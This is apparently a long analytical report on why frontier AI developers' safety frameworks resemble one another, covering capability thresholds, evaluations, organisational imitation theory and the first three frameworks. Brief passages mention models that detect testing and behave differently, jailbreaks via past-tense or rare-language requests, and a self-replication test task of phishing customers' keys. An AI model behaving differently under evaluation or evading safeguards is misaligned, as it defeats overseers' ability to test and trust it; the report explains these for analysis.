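# Imitation and convergence in AI developers' capability thresholds and safety commitments

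## What AI developers publish, and what they are uncertain about

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out longer tasks on a computer. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse and xAI makes Grok. People in the field call the most capable models of their time "frontier" models, and in this report "developers" are the companies that train them.

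Since 2023 these companies and several others have published rules for themselves about severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The rules are similar in many respects. The companies may have copied one another, shared an adviser, responded to government pressure, or reached similar answers because they were in similar positions. Telling these causes apart requires knowing something about what the documents contain and what their writers could not know at the time.

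### Safety frameworks and the terms in them

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers began publishing them voluntarily, but California and the European Union now have laws that require similar documents. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with those laws.

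Most frameworks rest on conditional promises of the form "if the model can do X, then we must do Y". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI does not release it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI counts only help beyond what the same novice could get from the tools of 2021, according to the extract in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

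The "if" half of such a rule is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it must have stronger safeguards. Developers usually describe this level in words, not as a test score. OpenAI's highest threshold for computer security, labeled Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, that its model Astra was the first to meet that description.

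Developers find out whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Anthropic tested the biological knowledge of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in several ways. It ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices with a task. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored the model's answers to a public set of biology questions.

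The "then" half of the rule calls for safeguards, which make a dangerous ability less likely to lead to harm. Some safeguards control what passes between the user and the model. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions.

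Developers and regulators also measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about twelve days.

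Training compute is attractive to regulators because developers can measure it, but it is only a rough guide to danger. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

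### What a developer cannot know in advance

A developer that writes a rule like OpenAI's has to guess what effects the capability would have, whether the safeguards will be enough, and what rivals will do in the meantime.

Someone who gets answers about pathogens from a model must still obtain materials, carry out laboratory work and release the result to mount an attack, and a test on a computer covers little of this. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models also detect when they are being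 tested and behave differently.

In the announcement of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its models now pass most of the biological risk tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

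The wording of a rule can hide this uncertainty. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's biological threshold as unclear about whether it means a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or one that enables all of them. Among a million people with basic training, 0.01% would be a hundred people.

It is also hard to establish whether a safeguard is enough, because people actively look for ways around it. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data. Developers hire testers to find such gaps first, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist. Bengio and colleagues report that the outcome depends on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to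 meet a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet give a comparable figure for an AI model. There is also no established procedure for checking a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The usual response is to stack several safeguards, and how much that helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers stops nine attacks in ten. One attack in a thousand gets through all three if the failures are unrelated, but one in ten gets through if the same attacks defeat every layer.

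Anthropic no longer tries to settle in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, states that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail on either. The policy asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and concedes that developers may differ a great deal on what counts as a good argument.

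Developers are also uncertain about their rivals. Companies keep much of their testing private, and the leading ones have in-house models more capable than anything they sell, so no company can see exactly how far ahead or behind it is. It also cannot know whether the others would match a precaution that takes substantial resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor without such monitoring can use that capacity for training or serving customers.

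Lost sales are not the only worry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. It says this has not happened so far. The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, though that does not make it wrong.

OpenAI's leaders have since made a related case. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed late in 2026 that developers agree on common capability thresholds and measures of progress, partly so that those who put safety first do not fall behind as a result. As part of this, they proposed publishing OpenAI's progress on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), which companies would normally treat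 as sensitive. Sharing such figures would reduce developers' uncertainty about their rivals' progress more than their uncertainty about their rivals' intentions.

### Why the level of a threshold is a judgement

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more measurable than most because it includes numbers. The concern is that AI systems could speed up AI development until dangerous abilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of progress in AI capabilities has doubled, or the company expects it to, and automated research is a plausible main cause.

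Anthropic illustrates the doubling using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. If developers use three times as much compute in a normal year as in the year before, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, two such years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

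The factor of two does not come from an experiment. In the same example, a threshold at one and a half times the normal rate would correspond to 27-fold growth, and one at three times the normal rate to 729-fold growth. Which of these is dangerous depends on how quickly companies and governments can adapt their protections, which a test of the model does not measure. The normal rate is itself an estimate, because Anthropic has to compare actual progress with the progress it would have expected without significant help from AI.

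The wording has also changed. In February 2026 the policy referred to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained on its page of policy updates that some readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress. The previous version of the policy had a lower threshold for AI research, and the company wrote earlier in the year that confirming that a model had not reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

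In the autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and warned in an amended prospectus that it might soon meet its AI self-improvement threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company also admitted there that it had not always noticed a marked acceleration immediately and might miss one in future. On 9 November it published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, the answer depended on whether Anthropic considered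 what it had observed or what it expected, and its policy allows either.

### Convergence and imitation

This much uncertainty gives developers an obvious reason to look at what others have done, and theories of copying start from that reason. Convergence means that developers' rules or conduct become measurably more alike, whatever the cause. Imitation, which means adopting a practice because another organisation has adopted it, is one possible cause, so similar rules are not in themselves a sign of copying.

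If two restaurants on the same street drop oysters in the same week, anyone who reads their menus can see that they have converged. A customer has two separate reasons to avoid oysters if each kitchen tested its own delivery and found it contaminated, but only one if the second cook only copied the first, even if the whole street then did the same.

The same holds for safety rules, and the difference can be large. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a developer that studies a rule for itself adopts it 60% of the time when the rule is sound and 40% of the time when it is not. One adoption then multiplies the odds that the rule is sound by 60/40, or 1.5. Twelve adoptions after separate studies multiply the odds by 1.5¹², or about 130. If one developer studied the rule and the other eleven copied it without checking it, the factor is still 1.5. Real developers probably fall somewhere in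 between, borrowing the outline of a rule and checking parts of it.

The calculation also assumes that the twelve developers make their mistakes independently. They might share mistakes even if none of them copied a rival. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, before any company had published one, and companies that draw on the same adviser or the same few studies can all be wrong in the same way.

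Comparing documents is enough to establish convergence, but establishing imitation requires evidence about why a company acted. Such evidence is scarce, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones, and cites as evidence that theirs came out later. That order is consistent with imitation, but equally consistent with the companies having had a common adviser.

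*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a more direct account of how a practice spreads, from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. If he is right, this is imitation, and it is no evidence that the practice reduces any danger, because the companies are responding to what candidates say they like. Candidates may not even be reporting their real preferences, since thezvi worries that those who want to fit in at Anthropic will name whatever practice they think it wants to hear about.

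## Why uncertain organisations copy one another

Decades before any AI developer wrote a safety framework, sociologists and economists were studying why firms, schools and hospitals often come to resemble one another even when each is trying to solve its own problems. Their theories differ on who copies whom and on how much anyone learns when a rule spreads.

### Three pressures towards likeness

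Much of this research goes back to *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), in which the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked "why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices". Organisations in a new field can differ a good deal. Once the field has settled, DiMaggio and Powell argued, managers acting rationally make their organisations more alike as they try to change them. They called this process isomorphism, from the Greek for "same shape", and traced it to three causes.

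Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, like those in California and the European Union, make developers more alike in this way. A large customer can have the same effect by buying only from suppliers that hold a particular certificate.

Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who trained in the same departments and read the same journals tend to share an idea of proper practice, and they take it with them when they change employers. A safety researcher who moves between two AI developers might write similar rules at both, even if neither company has looked at the other's rules.

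DiMaggio and Powell use the term "mimetic isomorphism" for copying under uncertainty. Managers who do not understand a technology well, or cannot say exactly what they want to achieve, model their organisation on one that looks successful. One of DiMaggio and Powell's examples is the Japanese government of the late nineteenth century, which sent officials to study the courts and police in France and the navy and postal system in Britain. Whether or not a practice works, copying it saves managers the work of finding their own answer and helps them defend the decision if it turns out badly.

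The article also hypothesises that organisations grow more alike when they depend on the same sources of money and other resources, when their goals are ambiguous and their technology uncertain, and when their staff belong to a profession. AI developers meet all of these conditions to some degree. They buy chips from a few suppliers, cannot yet measure the risks their rules address, and hire from the same pool of researchers. The theory therefore predicts that their rules will be similar, but similarity alone is little help in identifying which pressure caused it.

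The categories also fit the AI case imperfectly. DiMaggio and Powell treated consulting firms as a channel of mimetic isomorphism, because a few large consultancies carry the same models from client to client. But companies that take an outline from the same adviser can end up alike without looking at each other. METR was describing the idea of a safety framework before any developer had published one, so a common source has to count as a separate explanation.

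### Copying the common, the prestigious and the successful

*Modes of interorganizational imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) distinguishes three ways an uncertain organisation may choose whom or what to copy. In frequency imitation, it adopts a practice because many others already have. In trait imitation, it copies organisations with certain features, such as size or prestige. In outcome imitation, it copies a practice that seems to have worked well for others.

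Haunschild and Miner tested the distinction on 539 corporate acquisitions from 1988 to 1993, looking at which investment bank each company chose to advise it. The choice suits the question because companies can see which banks other buyers used and what those buyers paid. Buyers usually pay a premium over the target's market price, and a low premium generally counts as a good result for them.

All three kinds of imitation occurred, independently of one another. Outcome imitation was the most limited, since companies learned from others' results only when those results were very clear. According to Stanford University, which publicized the study, companies were more likely to choose banks associated with low-premium deals. But they sometimes chose banks associated with high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

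Companies were sometimes unsure what the target company was worth, for instance, or whether a banker was highly skilled. Such uncertainty made them copy common choices more (frequency imitation), but it increased only some forms of copying the best companies (trait imitation) or copying what had worked (outcome imitation). This supports DiMaggio and Powell's claim in a narrower form.

If AI developers behave similarly, outcome imitation should be rare among safety rules. A rule against helping someone build a biological weapon has done its job if nothing happens, but nothing may also happen under a poor rule or no rule. Failures are much easier to see, so developers may copy one another's fixes after an accident more readily than precautions that worked.

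Frequency and trait imitation would be easier to tell apart. In frequency imitation, a developer adopts the elements that most frameworks share, and becomes more likely to do so with each new framework. In trait imitation, it follows a company it admires, even if nobody else has done so yet. These predictions are extrapolated from how companies choose investment banks, which is a very different decision. Companies hire investment banks hundreds of times a year and learn the price of the deal soon afterwards, whereas only about a dozen AI developers have written a framework, and most of the dangers the frameworks cover have yet to occur.

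### Learning from rivals and keeping up with them

A company can also copy a competitor without believing that the competitor knows anything useful. The review *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two broad groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others they believe are better informed, while in rivalry-based theories, they imitate to keep level with competitors or to limit rivalry.

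A tourist who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using other people's information. A petrol station owner who matches a price cut across the road does so to keep her customers, not because she has learned anything about what petrol is worth. She may even be sure that both stations will lose money. Amodei's story about recruits, if accurate, also describes rivalry-based imitation, with companies competing for staff.

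Both motives can lead a developer to adopt a rival's safety rule, but they give it different reasons to keep the rule later. A developer that trusted the rival's judgement needs that judgement less once it has run good tests of its own. If those tests support the rule, it should keep the rule even if the rival drops it. A developer that only wanted to keep level has a reason to drop the rule when the rival does, whatever the tests show, because the rule now restricts it but not the rival. Fear of losing position and shortage of money may each strengthen or weaken such matching, and organisation researchers have separate theories about each.

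Matching can also make precautions easier. Two developers may each want another month to test their models but release them early because neither trusts the other to wait. If each can rely on the other to match a delay, neither falls behind the other by delaying. Lieberman and Asaba's phrase about limiting rivalry covers both this case and less welcome ones, such as companies that avoid competing on price.

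### How a wrong rule can spread among careful companies

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that copying can go wrong even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody wants to conform. It defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice, after seeing what earlier people did, is to follow them regardless of his own information. In one of its examples, a referee who knows that another journal has already rejected a manuscript has some reason to think less of it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections has more.

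Their basic model is simple enough to work through using safety rules as an example. Suppose that companies decide one after another whether to adopt a rule. The rule is either worth adopting or not, and at the start both are equally likely. Each company runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It can see what earlier companies decided, but not the results of their tests. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it decides by tossing a coin.

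Suppose the rule is sound. Firm A has only its own test, so it adopts the rule with probability 0.7. If A adopts, Firm B can infer that A's test was favourable. B then adopts if its own test is favourable too. If B's test is unfavourable, the two tests cancel out and B tosses a coin. B therefore follows A with probability 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85, and the probability that both adopt is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595.

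Now suppose that both have adopted and Firm C's test comes out unfavourable. C does not know whether B adopted because of a favourable test or a coin toss. Two adoptions in a row happen 59.5% of the time if the rule is sound and 19.5% of the time if it is not, so seeing them multiplies the odds that the rule is sound by about 3.05. C's own test multiplies the odds by 30/70, or about 0.43. The combined odds are about 1.31 to 1, a probability of 57%, so C adopts the rule despite its test. Firm D can work out that C would have adopted whatever its test had shown. D therefore learns nothing from C's decision and faces the same choice that C did, as does every company after it.

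The same process can lead companies to reject a sound rule. A's test of such a rule is unfavourable with probability 0.3. When that happens, A rejects the rule, and B also rejects it with probability 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65. The probability that both reject it is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and if they do, every later company rejects it too.

In the remaining 21% of cases, A and B make different decisions. C can infer that their tests disagreed, so it starts afresh as A did, and the next pair of companies has the same chances of going right, going wrong or disagreeing. Adding up all the ways of going wrong gives

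0.195 + (0.21 × 0.195) + (0.21² × 0.195) + … = 0.195 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247.

The sequence ends in a wrong cascade about 25% of the time. By symmetry, the figure is the same for adopting an unsound rule.

A company that ignored everyone else and relied on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others helps a little. Sharing test results would help far more. If eleven companies published their results and all followed the majority, they would be wrong only if at least six tests were wrong. The chance that exactly *k* tests are wrong is C(11, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tests out of eleven. Adding this up for *k* from six to eleven gives about 7.8%. A twelfth test, with a coin toss to settle ties, leaves the figure unchanged. Even three companies that pooled their results would be wrong only 21.6% of the time, less often than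 an endless line of companies that watched one another's decisions.

Better tests reduce the error in both cases, but they reduce it much more when companies share results. If each test is right 90% of the time, about 6% of sequences still end in a wrong cascade, while the majority of eleven pooled tests would be wrong about 0.03% of the time.

The model also puts numbers on the earlier point that a row of adoptions may prove little. If tests are again right 70% of the time, twelve adoptions by companies that each relied only on their own test would multiply the odds that the rule was sound by (7/3)¹², or about 26,000. If the same companies could see one another's decisions, twelve adoptions in a row would multiply the odds by only about 3, because only A and B contribute any evidence.

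### Who goes first, and what stops a cascade

Bikhchandani and colleagues found that very small differences between companies can have large effects. Suppose that Firm A's test is right 71% of the time and every other company's is right 70% of the time. Because A's test is slightly better, B should follow A even when its own test gives a different result, and so should every later company. The whole industry then relies on a single test and is wrong 29% of the time. If A's test were right only 69% of the time, B would follow its own result, and later companies would have two tests to learn from.

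In the basic model the order of decisions is fixed, but the economists thought the best-informed would plausibly tend to decide first, because they gain least from waiting to see what others do. They also observed that the reverse order might be better for society, since a well-informed latecomer can break a cascade that others started. For safety rules, this would mean the developer with the best reputation for safety work might be the worst one to publish first, at least if the others would then stop checking for themselves.

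Unlike most other causes of uniformity, a cascade is easy to break, because later adopters add no evidence and so do not strengthen it. Uniformity does get harder to disturb as it spreads when a law punishes those who deviate, or when a practice becomes more useful as more people follow it. Suppose that a thousand companies have adopted a rule and somebody publishes an unfavourable study that is right only 65% of the time, making it less reliable than any company's private test. The study lowers the odds that the rule is sound from about 3.05 to about 1.64. A company whose own test is also unfavourable now puts the odds at about 0.7 and rejects the rule, so later companies can again learn something from its decision.

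In their simulations, companies whose private tests were right 75% of the time had an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth decision. Adding an average of one public result per thousand decisions raised this to 86%, and adding ten raised it to 98%. But a weak public result that arrives before anyone has decided can make the first companies' decisions less informative, which can leave some later companies worse off than if nobody had published anything.

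The paper also contains a possible real case from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could choose to plant hybrid corn. It yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers who used it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the growers were copying one another and how much each was judging the corn by its taste.

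Watching one another does not always lead people into a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the thirty years of research that followed, and describes cases in which observation pools people's information efficiently and others in which it stops them learning altogether.

### How well the model fits a dozen developers

The 25% figure follows from the assumptions and is not an estimate for AI companies. The 1992 paper lists conditions for using the model: people decide in sequence, combine their own information with what they see others do, respond to actions instead of talk, and face no penalties or other effects that push them towards uniformity. Safety frameworks appeared one after another, and developers have private test results, but the model otherwise fits them poorly.

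AI developers publish long documents that explain their decisions, and many also release test results with their models. A reader of these documents knows more about a developer than Firm B knows about Firm A in the model. How much more depends on what developers keep private and whether their stated reasons are their real ones.

The choice in the model is also all or nothing, whereas a developer can borrow the outline of a rival's rule and set its own threshold. Others can then infer some of what the developer believes from the threshold it sets. If a company adopts a biological threshold but sets it high, others can see that it has doubts. This difference matters for the theory because economists have found that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one.

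Revision also weakens the case for a lasting cascade. Each company in the cascade model decides once, while Anthropic is already on version 3.4 of its policy. A company has little reason to change its rule unless it learns something new, but developers test every major AI model, and each round of tests may produce evidence they lacked when they wrote the rule. A mistaken rule should therefore not last as long as it would in the cascade model. But companies that adopted a rule because they trusted another developer's judgement also have a reason to follow when that developer changes it, so revisions can spread through copying too.

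The calculation for eleven companies, like the earlier one for twelve adoptions, assumes that mistakes are independent. If all eleven relied on one study with a 70% chance of being right, pooling would not help, and they would have a 30% chance of being wrong. Unlike in the model, the burden of a safety rule also depends on whether rivals adopt it, so a company may reject a rule it believes is sound.

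A cascade can begin even among a small number of developers. If each company's tests are right 70% of the time, there is a 95.6% chance that one has begun by the time four companies have decided. The small number does affect how companies behave, however. In the model, companies don't care what later ones do and so don't try to influence them, whereas Anthropic openly hopes that other developers will adopt policies like its own. A company that wants followers may adopt a rule to influence them even when its own evidence is weak, which will mislead those who treat its decision as a judgement on the evidence.

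### Alike on paper

A company may adopt a rule without following it, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. Meyer and Rowan (1977) raised this possibility in *Institutionalized Organizations*, several years before DiMaggio and Powell wrote. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) from what its members do each day. Organisations often adopt a policy because the public, the courts or the professions think they should have it. The policy brings them legitimacy and resources, including easier access to loans and investment, whether or not it improves their work.

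A policy written to satisfy general expectations may be a bad fit for the work itself. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often respond by keeping the policy separate from the work, which they called decoupling. Goals become vague, inspection becomes a formality and data on results disappear from view. In their examples, hospitals treat patients and schools produce students, both of which are easier to demonstrate than cures or learning. Meyer and Rowan did not think this required dishonesty, since people inside and outside the organisation act in good faith and trust that the others are doing their jobs.

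Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. A school-leaver's education, for example, is harder to inspect than a car. An AI model is somewhere in between. Its users quickly notice if it writes bad code, but they cannot tell whether its developer has adequate protection against biological misuse. Practice is therefore likely to match policy more closely on usefulness than on severe risks.

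Meyer and Rowan wrote that organisations in the same industry may have similar structures but "may show much diversity in actual practice". Comparing AI developers' frameworks can therefore overstate how alike the companies are. Two developers may promise the same safeguards at the same threshold, but one may test thoroughly while the other runs quick tests and interprets unclear results in its own favour. Better evidence would come from occasions when following the rule was against a developer's interests, for example when a test result delayed a release.

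In *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), Westphal, Gulati and Shortell examined how more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management, an approach in which staff continually measure and improve their own work. Early adopters tended to fit the practice to their needs and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to take the standard form and gained legitimacy.

By this point, hospitals without a quality programme might have had to explain why, which would have given them a reason to adopt one in a form everybody would recognise. If AI developers followed the same pattern, the earliest frameworks would differ according to each company's work, and later ones would be closer to a template. Later adopters may also use a template because they know it works or because a law prescribes it. Adopting the standard form doesn't prove that a company ignores it afterwards. The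 study does suggest that researchers should examine what each developer adopted as well as when.

### Telling copying from other causes

In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), Mizruchi and Fein examined how other scholars had used DiMaggio and Powell's article and found that they had favoured mimetic isomorphism over the other two kinds. When organisations grew more alike, these scholars often attributed it to copying, although coercion or professional norms could have produced the same result.

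When organisations respond to the same conditions, it is easy to mistake this for copying, because a natural test for copying is whether an organisation becomes more likely to adopt a practice as more of its peers do. People on a wet street open umbrellas because of the rain, even though the number already open predicts well whether the next person will open one. Similarly, a developer may publish a framework soon after several others because all of them expect the same law or have just built equally capable models.

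Developers may converge for four main reasons: they copy one another, draw on a common source, respond to common pressure, or face similar circumstances. Copying includes both information-based and rivalry-based imitation. Four kinds of observation can help distinguish these explanations, though none is conclusive on its own.

The order of adoption is the easiest evidence to establish. A company cannot copy a rule it has no way of knowing about yet, so dates can show that copying did not happen. They are much weaker evidence that it did, partly because a framework takes time to write. A company that publishes in May might have finished most of its draft before a rival published in March.

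Acknowledged borrowing, whether in the document itself, internal records or staff testimony, is more direct evidence of copying, but it is rare. Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate copying, since some would like credit for leading the others and some would rather not admit to following.

Shared arbitrary details can be evidence of copying because the problem itself does not dictate them. Mapmakers have sometimes added streets that do not exist so that they can tell when a competitor has copied their map. Safety frameworks contain details that are nearly as arbitrary. No experiment produced the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, so a rival's use of the same factor would be some evidence of borrowing, though not strong evidence, because two is an obvious number to choose. A less natural figure or an odd turn of phrase would be stronger evidence. If an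 adviser had used the detail earlier, however, both companies may have taken it from the adviser.

The best evidence of whether companies copy one another may be how they respond when a leading company changes its rule. If the leader does so for its own reasons, and others soon make the same change with no new law or evidence to prompt them, copying is the most likely explanation. If the others keep the old rule, their reasons for having it no longer depend on the leader, and perhaps never did. This test is harder to apply when the leader is responding to something that affects every company.

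| Explanation | Order of adoption | Acknowledged borrowing | Shared arbitrary details | After a leader changes its rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Others adopt after they could have seen the leader's rule | They cite the leader, or staff confirm that they used its rule | Details first appear in the leader's document | Others soon make the same change, without any new outside cause |
| Common source | All adopt after the source's advice appears, in any order | They cite the same adviser or study | Details appear in the source, including some that the leader left out | Others stay as they were unless the source's advice changes |
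| Common pressure | Adoptions cluster around a law, deadline or public demand | They cite the law or demand | Details match its wording, with little likeness elsewhere | Others stay as they were while the pressure lasts |
| Common circumstances | Each adopts when it reaches the same situation, such as a certain level of capability | They cite their own tests or experience | There are few, beyond what the problem requires | Others change only if their own situation does |

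More than one row can apply to the same rule. A developer may publish a framework because a law requires it, take the structure from an adviser and copy one threshold from a rival. It therefore often makes more sense to ask the question about a single clause than about a whole document.

No published study appears to have tested these theories directly on AI developers' frameworks. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks shows that they are similar, but not why. Haunschild and Miner's statistical approach could not be repeated with so few companies, particularly when a new law, a new model and a rival's announcement can all arrive within a few months. The evidence has to come from the history of particular rules, including when each company wrote them, whose wording it used and what it did when others changed theirs.

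## The first three frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Anthropic's acknowledgements show that the idea for its policy came from METR, its adviser, although METR published its own description of what such a document should contain on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect.

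### METR's outline

METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. It became a separate organisation, named METR, in December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that the team had been consulting "several parties" about such policies, and credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the policies' content and design.

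The outline has five parts. A developer names the dangerous abilities that would make it unsafe to continue (limits), the safeguards that would contain them (protections) and the tests that would give early warning (evaluation). It also commits to pausing if a model passes the limits before the safeguards are ready (response), and explains how others can check that it is keeping its commitments (accountability).

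METR illustrated this with two dangers. The first was a model that could guide would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols. The developer would have to withhold the model until it could reliably prevent such help, and stop building further models with that ability until it could protect the weights from theft. The second was a model that could acquire money and computers, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. A developer that found this ability too early might confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause development.

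METR expected the approach to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and it openly offered a template with sample wording for each of the five parts.

### Three companies fill it in

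Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy that its commitments were "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". Its announcement credited the team with originating the framework that inspired its approach. Amodei said at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, in remarks Anthropic published, that the Alignment Research Center had suggested such policies and that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one. These statements deserve some trust because a company that wants to be known for leading the others had little reason to credit others with the idea.

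Anthropic's main addition was a scale of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 and thought its rivals' models probably belonged there too. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

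For self-replication, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to build a working imitation of Anthropic's service at a misspelt web address and collect the access keys of customers who mistyped it. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

Once a test gave a warning, Anthropic would check whether it had the security measures for the next level. If it didn't, it would pause training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones proved too cautious, but if the danger was close, it would not resume training until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

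OpenAI announced its Preparedness team before it had a framework, in a statement for the same British summit. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. The framework covers four areas of risk, each graded from low to critical on a four-level scale, and OpenAI planned to grade every model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI also recognised "other organizations" for publishing responsible scaling policies, but it linked those words to ARC Evals' post and named no rival. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes OpenAI's document as structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline, and notes that ARC Evals had tested both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before their release.

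*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework the following May. The framework was built around seven "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk. In a footnote, Google DeepMind cited a British government paper on safety processes, METR's post, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's preparedness page. It kept a similar footnote in the third version, and in 2026 it updated the links to include newer documents from Anthropic. Google DeepMind therefore knew of its rivals' work when it wrote the framework, though the footnote does not establish what it took from each source.

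| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Misuse for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks; autonomy and self-replication | Cybersecurity; biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy, including AI research | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
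| Tiers | Safety levels for the model as a whole, with levels above 3 left for later | Low, medium, high and critical, in each area separately | Seven critical capability levels, plus separate scales for security and for deployment safeguards |
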